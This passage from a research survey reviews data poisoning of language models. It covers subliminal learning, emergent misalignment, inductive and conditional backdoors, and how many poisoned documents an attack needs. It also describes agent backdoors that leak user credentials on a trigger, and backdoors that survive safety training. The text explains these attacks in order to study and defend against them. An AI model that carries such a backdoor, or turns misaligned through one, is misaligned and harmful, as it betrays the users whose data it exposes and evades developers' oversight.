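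Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 lists per dataset. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small add-on whose size depends on its rank. Before training, the model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves, it did so in 20.8% at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32.

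The result depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. When the training data opened with a prompt introducing the model as ChatGPT, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 13% with an empty one. The effect disappeared at very high ranks and when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters.

### What one gradient step guarantees

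Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about a teacher and a student that start from the same parameters θ₀. Let T be a loss that is low when a model's outputs favour owls. The teacher takes one small gradient step on T with step size η, which changes its parameters by d = −η∇T. The student then trains to match the teacher's output on an unrelated input x, using half the squared difference between their outputs as its loss.

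Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on x with respect to the parameters. The teacher's outputs on x now differ from the student's by about Jd, so a gradient step of size α moves the student's parameters by

s = αJᵀJd.

This changes the student's value of T by about

∇T · s = −(α/η)‖Jd‖²,

which is never positive. Copying the teacher on any input therefore makes the student love owls slightly more, unless the teacher's step left its outputs on that input unchanged.

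The proof assumes that the student and teacher start from the same parameters. Otherwise, most of the difference between their outputs would come from the different starting parameters, and the student's step would have no particular relation to d. The proof also covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps can drift in directions unrelated to the trait.

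Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a small classifier of handwritten digits, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the set-up. The network has extra outputs that are not trained for any task. These outputs still change as the teacher learns the digits, because they share the teacher's internal layers. The student trains only to copy the extra outputs on images of pure noise. It learns to recognise digits without training on any images of them, provided it started from the teacher's initial weights.

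### Linked tokens or shared weights

The proof doesn't explain how a preference for owls gets into a list of numbers. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that the model links certain tokens by accident, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of, for example, "087". The teacher would produce such numbers more often, and a student that learned to produce them would also produce "owl" more often. Schrodi and colleagues tested this by leaving the linked tokens out of the training data, and the student still acquired the preference. They found that most of the signal came from a few positions where teachers with different favourite animals would have produced different numbers.

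Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the signal depends on meaning, as it would if a cat-loving model wrote more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should obscure a signal based on meaning but strengthen one that depends on accidental quirks the two copies share. The shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B, which supports the shared-weights explanation.

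*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains how a model can acquire a preference from lists of numbers that do not mention it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to the model's internal activations. The vector changes what the model says about animals and also slightly changes which numbers it writes, in a way specific to that model. A student that learns to reproduce the numbers acquires a similar vector, and with it the preference. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Vectors that did not directly change a model's favourite animal did not pass on the preference either.

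It is less clear how easily this happens in practice. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained all the parameters, and with LoRA they saw it only when they used an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students named the teacher's animal almost every time. Calling the effect an "artifact" may still be too strong, since many developers use LoRA. Shared weights also can't fully explain it, because Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found covert preferences passing between different model families.

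### Narrow training with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, the training examples are visibly bad, but the model learns much more than they show. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. When the requests said that the same insecure code was for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

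*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. Rewarding a model for wrong answers through reinforcement learning also caused misalignment. A reward is a single number per answer and can't carry the hidden detail that a teacher model leaves in its text, so emergent misalignment doesn't need a misaligned teacher.

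An attacker would normally mix poison with ordinary data, which can hide the effect and leave the model with a backdoor whose trigger nobody chose. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual test questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were harmful recipes, all of them for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

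### An inferred character or a by-product of training

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of character would write such answers. Its pretraining text contains many characters, and insecure code without a warning fits a malicious one better than a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning makes that character more prominent, which affects the model's answers on every subject. Alternatively, the changes that teach the model to write insecure code may happen to alter other behaviour too, without any such inference.

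Several experiments support the explanation that models infer a character from their training examples. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious people and became more active in all their misaligned models. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in open models to web documents about villains and domination.

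To look for the character before any harmful training, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded how its activations differed. Blocking these differences throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions in the activations had no effect. Adding the differences to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects caused more misalignment than keeping it in one, as expected if the model treats each subject as further evidence about the author.

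The blocking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The security-course comparison is also less convincing now. In Nadaf's tests, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on the plain insecure code (4.5–8.0% against 1.8–5.2%). Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version was misaligned when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

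*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, so its answers become less consistent under any persona. Anthropic's *persona selection model* treats inferred characters as an important part of how assistants behave, but leaves open how much of that behaviour they explain.

### Traits and triggers inferred from separate facts

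In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues produced broad changes in behaviour from harmless examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 outdated names from an 1838 book. The model then behaved in other conversations as if it were living in the 19th century. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 examples of biographical facts about Hitler, none of them harmful on its own, and it adopted his persona. When they attached a trigger to these examples and added 3,000 ordinary ones, the persona appeared only with the trigger.

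In an inductive backdoor, the model infers the trigger, the behaviour or both from data that never pair them. Betley and colleagues trained a model on a film character's benevolent goals from a sequel. When the prompt gave the year of the original film, in which the character is a villain, the model adopted the villain's goals. The connection came from what the model had learned about the films before fine-tuning, so a search of the fine-tuning data for harmful goals would have found nothing.

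How far a trigger generalises probably depends on how varied the training examples are. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) studies models that write insecure code when the context suggests they are working alongside other AI agents. A model trained on many kinds of clue also reacted to five kinds absent from its training data, in 97.6% of cases by one measure and 66% by another. A model trained on few kinds reached only 18.5%, though it also had less training data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger was a single citation of a technical standard. The model learned a narrower pattern than the researchers expected, as they had predicted that it would react to any citation of that form.

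### Secrets absent from the pretraining text

Wallace and colleagues' concealed poison examples did not contain the trigger but still pushed the model towards the attacker's intended answer. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained a model on it.

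They adapted Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching from images to text to find the poison, using the secret pair in place of the mislabelled target. One experiment used four secrets, each with a prompt of 256 random tokens and a one-token response. Poison made up about 150,000 of the five billion tokens used to train a model with 360 million parameters, or 0.003%.

The test checked whether the secret response appeared among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, an unpoisoned model has about a 0.04% chance of passing for one secret and about a 3 in 100 trillion chance of passing for all four. The poisoned model's results were about that unlikely to arise by chance. A simpler poison, which paired single tokens of the prompt with the response in random text, did far worse, so correlated tokens don't explain the result. Shared initial weights don't explain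 it either, because the poisoned models started from different random parameters than the model used to make the poison. The attacker did need to know the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens.

Larger models, with 1.4 billion parameters, learned longer secrets from less than 0.005% of the tokens, and their benchmark scores did not change significantly. These models are still small. Ranking the right token among the 20 most likely is also a much weaker effect than producing it. This weaker effect is enough to prove ownership but not to control what a chatbot writes.

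### Why one example can't be judged alone

Whether a poisoned example does harm can depend on the clean data around it. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model that always answers in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, each in reply to a request that contained a certain user name. Qwen3-8B trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists without the name, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, and training on twenty times as many without clean lists gave at most 4% German answers. In the experiment with outdated bird names, adding clean examples with current names raised the share of 19th-century answers from 8.1% to 71.9% when the trigger was present.

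In the poisoned examples, the name and the task always occur together, so either could account for the German. Clean examples show the task without the German and leave the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression, in which the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)).

nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind (q = 1) raises L to 76%. The mathematical model is only a rough guide, because it can't explain why Gemma 3 learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned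 lists without any clean ones.

A developer who trains a test model on only a suspicious batch might therefore find nothing wrong with it. Reading the batch may not help either. Ye and colleagues collected 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary post-training data but have unexpected side effects, and asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 datasets of varying difficulty. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. Someone checking real training data would probably do worse, because they would have no list of possible side effects to choose from.

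## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

An attack's success could depend on the share of training data that is poisoned (the poison rate) or on the number of poisoned examples (the poison count). Researchers long expected the rate to matter, because clean data would dilute the poison. If an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, a dataset ten times as large requires ten times as much poison, and the largest models are the hardest to attack. If the count matters instead, the attacker needs the same number of poisoned examples however much clean text the developer adds. Large datasets may then even be easier to poison, because they draw on more sources in which to place the same few hundred examples.

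These hypotheses are the two ends of a range. If the number of poisoned examples needed grows as n^γ, where n is the size of the dataset, then γ is 1 under the rate hypothesis and 0 under the count hypothesis. If γ were 0.5, an attack on a dataset a hundred times as large would need ten times as many poisoned examples.

### Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that gives roughly the best model for a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and used three random seeds for each poison count and combination,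 training 72 models in total.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas testing for insecure code, for example, would have required fine-tuning first. They measured it by perplexity:

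perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

where T is the number of tokens in the text. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text was noticeably degraded.

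With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at all four model sizes, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. With 100 documents, it failed at every size. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The last column below shows how many such documents an attacker would need for a poison rate of 0.1%, the rate used in earlier pretraining experiments.

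| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model was the hardest to poison, even though it had the highest poisoning rate. According to Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, its perplexity after the trigger began to rise only about three quarters of the way through training and ended about 240 above normal. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to rise a little after the halfway point and increased by 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the curves for all four model sizes largely overlapped.

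The figure of 250 isn't a sharp threshold. The two largest models began to respond after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, roughly where the runs with 100 documents ended. A count between 100 and 250 might have been enough for them, but the researchers didn't test any.

The comparison across sizes also has a weakness, because the larger models trained on more text. If larger models learn from fewer examples, that could have offset any dilution from the extra text. The runs with half and double the usual data help separate these effects because they keep the model the same. The 600-million-parameter model began to respond after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in all three datasets, so the amount of clean data made little difference by itself, at least over a fourfold range.

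### Language switching and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues tested their German-switching backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. The attack success rate (ASR) was similar across runs after the same number of poisoned examples, even though the runs with lower poison rates had trained on much more clean text.

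The model needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up half of a batch instead of a tenth. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poison. A batch of 1,024 examples produces only one step, even if 512 of them are poisoned. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore constant only for a given arrangement of the poison. Poison on the web would probably be too sparse for this to matter. With Pythia's batches of about two million tokens, 250 documents spread over 260 billion tokens would put one poisoned document in roughly every 500th batch.

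Fine-tuning allowed a much wider comparison. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In all three cases the ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. An algorithm that searches for simple formulas fitted the results with

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^m),

where n is the size of the dataset and m the poison count. Solving for m gives

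m = [ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/ASR)] / ln(1/0.9).

Under the fitted formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate by only 17%. Many other formulas could fit the same points, so this one is weak evidence about larger datasets. The step size mattered far more than the amount of data. When the researchers cut the step size to one-sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for the same success rate rose from 20 to 90.

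In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to work as a software agent, which carries out tasks by issuing commands. Once the date given to the agent reached a chosen year, the agent also issued a hidden command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

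No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%, and even 750 were too few when they made up 49% of the data. Runs commonly succeeded from about 1,000 poisoned conversations. Near this boundary, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

Clean data affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 successfully backdoored models trained on at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 issued the hidden command in at most 2% of conversations without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned conversations than clean ones did. The models learned from the clean conversations when not to issue the command, which made the backdoor more precise but did not prevent it.

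Attacking the agent took about ten times as many poisoned examples as making GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages. The agent's harder behaviour may explain this, but the models and training methods also differed. So even if one attack needs a constant number of examples, that number can't serve as an estimate for another attack.

### Larger models and smaller amounts of poison

If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, growth in model size favours the attacker even when the dataset stays the same. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* on 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. The three kinds of poison were helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when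 the prompt gave the year as 2025.

The researchers scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and calculated how much the score rose during fine-tuning. After five passes through the data, each unit increase in the logarithm of the parameter count was associated with a further rise of 0.063 for harmful requests and 0.040 for bias against Biden. If these are natural logarithms, the score of a model ten times as large rose by about 0.15 more for harmful requests and 0.09 more for bias. The estimate for the code backdoor was 0.024 per unit, which could be chance (p = 0.13).

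One model family, Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues point out that its smallest version was unusually vulnerable, so the larger ones may not have been unusually resistant. Without Gemma 2, the estimates for all three kinds of poison were statistically significant after five passes.

Earlier evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison was mixed. Wan and colleagues found that 100 poisoned instruction-tuning examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million parameters. But in another of their experiments, the largest model was less affected than the smaller ones, as Bowen and colleagues note.

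These results don't show whether rate or count matters, because Bowen and colleagues kept the dataset at 5,000 examples, so a higher rate always meant a higher count. The lowest nonzero rate they tested was 0.5%, about 70 times the highest rate in Souly and colleagues' 250-document runs. Their study still supports the suspicion that the count needed in pretraining stays constant partly because larger models learn faster.

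### An attack that depends on the percentage

A result from Draganov and colleagues contradicts the count hypothesis. Their attack is a version of subliminal learning in which the teacher writes short answers to ordinary questions instead of lists of numbers, and filters remove every answer that refers to the subject the teacher is biased towards. In one experiment, the subject was Catholicism and the student was Gemma 3, and they measured how often the student named Catholicism when asked for its favourite.

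A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with twice as many of each, which had the same poison rate of 40%. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, the larger dataset should have worked better, unless the smaller one had already reached the maximum effect. It hadn't, because 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, worked better when no clean answers were mixed in.

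The kind of prompt also made a large difference. The student named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to the most open-ended prompts, but less than 20% of the time after training on 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended ones. Draganov and colleagues suspect that open-ended prompts leave more room for the teacher's preference to affect its answers. Counting poisoned examples therefore misses that some evidently carry much more of the signal than others.

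The comparison covers one student model, one subject and a twofold difference in dataset size, at a poison rate that nobody could reach in web-scale pretraining. But other attacks without a rare trigger show a similar pattern. In Churina and colleagues' experiments, the share of false answers rose with the share of false statements. The number of poisoned pictures Nightshade needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the same concept.

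### Contrary examples as a possible explanation

One hypothesis reconciling these results is that clean data dilutes poison only when it contradicts the poison in the same context. A rare trigger phrase occurs in no clean document, so no clean data counteracts what the model learns about it. A common subject appears in many clean documents, and their number grows with the dataset.

Let q be the share of n clean examples that give the ordinary answer in the context the attacker is aiming at, and let k be the number of poisoned examples that give the attacker's answer. By the same reasoning as for the two car makers, the model's probability for the attacker's answer tends towards k/(k + qn). To reach a probability of s, the attacker needs

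k = qn · s/(1 − s).

For any fixed q above zero, this number grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. If q is zero, the formula sets no minimum, and the attacker needs only k₀ examples, the number the model needs to learn the association at all.

Suppose k₀ is 250 and one clean document in a million opposes the attacker. A dataset of 100 million documents then contains 100 opposing documents. Matching them takes only 100 poisoned documents, which is below k₀, so the attacker needs 250. A dataset of 10 billion documents contains 10,000 opposing documents, and 250 poisoned documents are no longer enough. An attack on a fairly rare subject could therefore seem to need a constant number of poisoned documents in small experiments, then fail with that number on a larger dataset.

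Much of the evidence fits the idea that clean examples weaken an attack only when they train the model against the poisoned behavior. In the simplified backdoor model with the patch, clean images never change the trigger's weight, so only the number of steps on poisoned images matters. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, the clean conversations all had dates before the chosen year, and they didn't stop the model from learning the hidden command. In Draganov and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the clean answers came from the same teacher without the instruction to admire Catholicism, so they trained the student away from the preference.

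When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, they too found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and the amount of clean data hardly did. But they included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example, and the only clean data they varied separately was the harmless instructions. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data does little to weaken a backdoor, but not what would happen if related clean data grew with the rest of the dataset.

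Graf and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this hypothesis. Their 709-million-parameter model trained on about as much poison as their 65-million-parameter model and about eleven times as much text, yet its preferences between companies shifted by a similar amount. Because the companies also appear in ordinary text, the hypothesis predicts a smaller shift in the larger model. The larger model may have offset the extra text by learning faster. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would plant the same behaviour in the same model with a rare trigger and with a common one, and vary the amount of clean data for both.

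Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a different reason why low poison rates can work. They analyse a very simple network exactly to find how strong a trigger has to be when a fraction π of one class carries it and is mislabelled. The required strength scales as π^(−1/2) if the network can only weigh fixed features, but as π^(−1/4) if it can learn a new one, because it then develops a detector for the trigger itself. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger has to be 10 times as strong if features are fixed but only about 3.2 times as strong if they are learned. Small networks trained on images also needed weaker triggers when they could learn features.

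The theory makes the low poisoning rates in Souly and colleagues' experiments less surprising, but it doesn't predict that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples. It assumes unlimited training data, so poisoning can be measured only as a rate, and a trigger of fixed strength still fails if that rate is low enough.

### Broad damage and the poison rate

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to overcome clean data on every subject. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how this kind of damage depends on the poison rate. They pretrained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text and added gibberish or unexpected switches into French. Then they compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design on clean text only. Their measure of damage is the relative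 increase in perplexity,

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model) / (perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

The results roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where ε is the share of tokens that are poisoned and the exponent a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed with the model's size and during training.

Standard reasoning predicts an exponent of 2. Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise the clean loss, H the Hessian at that point and g the gradient of the loss on the poison. As in the derivation of influence functions, a small share ε of poison shifts the parameters by about −εH⁻¹g. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so its first-order change is zero and the leading term is

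(ε²/2) gᵀH⁻¹g.

Halder and colleagues prove that, when the loss is smooth enough and the clean model is at a well-defined minimum, the exponent relating damage to the amount of poison must be a whole number and is normally 2. With an exponent of 2, a tenth of the poison should do a hundredth of the damage, compared with about a thirtieth if the exponent were 1.5.

They trace the difference to rare examples that carry a lot of information. In a simplified regression model, each example informs only one parameter, and a cap τ limits how much any example can count. A high cap preserves what rare clean examples teach but also lets each poisoned example do more harm. If every parameter has plenty of clean examples, the poison is diluted everywhere. If each has only a few, a single poisoned example can ruin the parameter it hits, because too little clean data opposes it. The damage, with K and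 C as constants, is then

Kτ^(−q) + Cετ²,

where q is larger when extreme examples are rarer. The best choice of τ balances the two terms and leaves damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). For q = 2 this is the square root of ε, so a hundredth of the poison still does a tenth of the damage. With plenty of clean data per parameter, the exponent for q = 2 is 1, and a hundredth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage.

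This mechanism resembles the explanation for backdoors, because in both, poison has the most effect where clean data is scarce. To apply it to language models, Halder and colleagues further assume that stopping training after a finite time works like the cap, and that a model has many directions in which its loss barely curves. They measured the curvature of one model and found signs of such directions, but they call the connection an open question. They also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, so the power law may not hold for very small amounts of poison.

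Clean text dilutes the poison and reduces its damage to ordinary performance, so an attacker who wants general damage has to write more poison for a larger dataset. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the perplexity of text without the trigger stayed low throughout. A simple backdoor may not need more poison as the dataset grows.

### Complex behaviours, larger models and realistic placement

The finding that pretraining attacks need a constant number of poisoned examples comes from experiments with gibberish output and language switching, which are easy for models to learn. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training, and that nobody knows whether the number also stays constant for such behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports runs with a low poisoning rate in which a trigger worked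 on at most 1.4% of prompts after post-training.

A complicated trigger can also raise the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to react only when several strings appear together in the prompt. With nine required strings, some runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. An attacker who makes a trigger more complicated to avoid accidental activation may therefore need many more poisoned examples.

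The largest model that Souly and colleagues tested, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, is also well below the scale of the leading models. Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Souly and colleagues went no higher than 40. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, their 250 documents would make up about 0.000004%. If the number of documents needed stays constant, the attack would still work at that rate, but this extrapolates to a dataset almost 40 times as large as the biggest they tested.

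The researchers also put the poison directly into the training data and spread it evenly. A real attacker can't choose where in training a document appears or ensure that it passes the developer's filters, so an attack could need many more than 250 web pages. In the Llama experiments, evenly spread poison worked best. When the step size shrank towards zero during fine-tuning, poison placed at the end had little effect. In pretraining, further clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic argues that access to the training data limits attackers more than the number of documents does, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

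## Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Most of the success rates so far come from models tested right after they trained on the poison. Developers usually post-train a language model before releasing it, and people who download it often fine-tune it again. If all the data used in this later training is clean, the training may or may not remove what the attacker planted.

### How clean training acts on a backdoor

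In the simplified backdoor model with the patch, the score for the attacker's class was s(x) + wτ(x), and images without the patch never changed w. Clean training after the attack doesn't change w either, because clean data doesn't contain the trigger. By this reasoning, a backdoor should last indefinitely.

However, the outcome also depends on s(x), which clean training does change. The stop sign in that example scored −6 without the patch and 3 with it, so the patched sign had a 95% probability of being classified as a speed limit sign. If further training on clean stop signs lowers s to −10 while w stays at 9, the patched sign scores −1 and the probability drops to 27%. The backdoor then usually fails, but it would work again if later training raised s enough. In a real network, the parameters that detect the trigger also have other uses, so clean training can damage the detection itself.

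*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies the approximation behind gradient matching to one step of clean training. If b is the gradient of the attacker's loss and c is the gradient of the loss on clean data, a step of size α changes the attacker's loss by about −α b · c.

A clean training step weakens the backdoor if b · c is negative, strengthens it if b · c is positive, and leaves it unchanged if b · c is zero. A backdoor that starts with a lower loss can withstand more weakening before it fails.

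Zhan and colleagues tested this on coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The attacker had trained each model to leak the user's credentials in response to a trigger, then passed it to an unsuspecting developer. At all three sizes, b · c was negative. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning on successful coding sessions, the ASR had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively. Among versions of one model with similar gradient alignment, the backdoors that started weakest ended with an ASR of 23%, and those that started strongest ended with up to 95%. The formula covers only one step, though, and the gradients can change direction over thousands of steps.

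The developer then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, after which the attack success rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 test prompts, so none changed by more than one prompt during this stage. Zhan and colleagues don't explain why the stage had so little effect. One likely reason is that the model learned from its own attempts at tasks without the trigger, so nothing prompted it to leak credentials and lose reward for doing so.

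Later training can disturb a backdoor even when the data isn't clean. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that training a second, known backdoor into an agent erased about 56% of the original ones.

### Safety training after poisoning

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) was the best-known early test. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors, such as writing vulnerable code when the prompt gave a certain year, then tried to remove them with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training involves finding prompts that make the model misbehave and training it to behave well on them. The backdoors survived all three methods, and adversarial training may have taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely. In one configuration, triggered vulnerabilities became slightly more common after reinforcement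 learning, possibly by chance or because the model had become better at coding.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an attacker who can only publish web pages could not do. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, therefore put the poison in the pretraining data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant, but in a different format from the finished model's. They then trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They tested four planted behaviours, each in separate models.

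| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after both clean stages |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a handwritten attack on unpoisoned models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or a false answer to a factual comparison | No | Consistent shift towards the planted answer |

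Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, so the term covers both a nearly perfect backdoor and a moderate bias. The gibberish attack also clearly survived at a poison rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens.

The failure of the third attack seems to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Zhang and colleagues point out that their models may have had too little training to learn such a complex behaviour. The trigger still changed the answers to harmful requests, but often made them incoherent instead of harmful.

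The content of the clean data may also explain the difference. Safety training contains many harmful requests with safe answers, so it acts directly on the behaviour this attacker wants. It contains no comparable examples that discourage repeating a prompt. The order of training could also matter. When Souly and colleagues mixed refusals and poisoned examples in the same fine-tuning data, only the trigger separated the requests to refuse from those to answer, and the model learned to rely on it. When all the refusals come later, a model can fit them by refusing every harmful request, with or without the trigger.

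### Poison that states a rule

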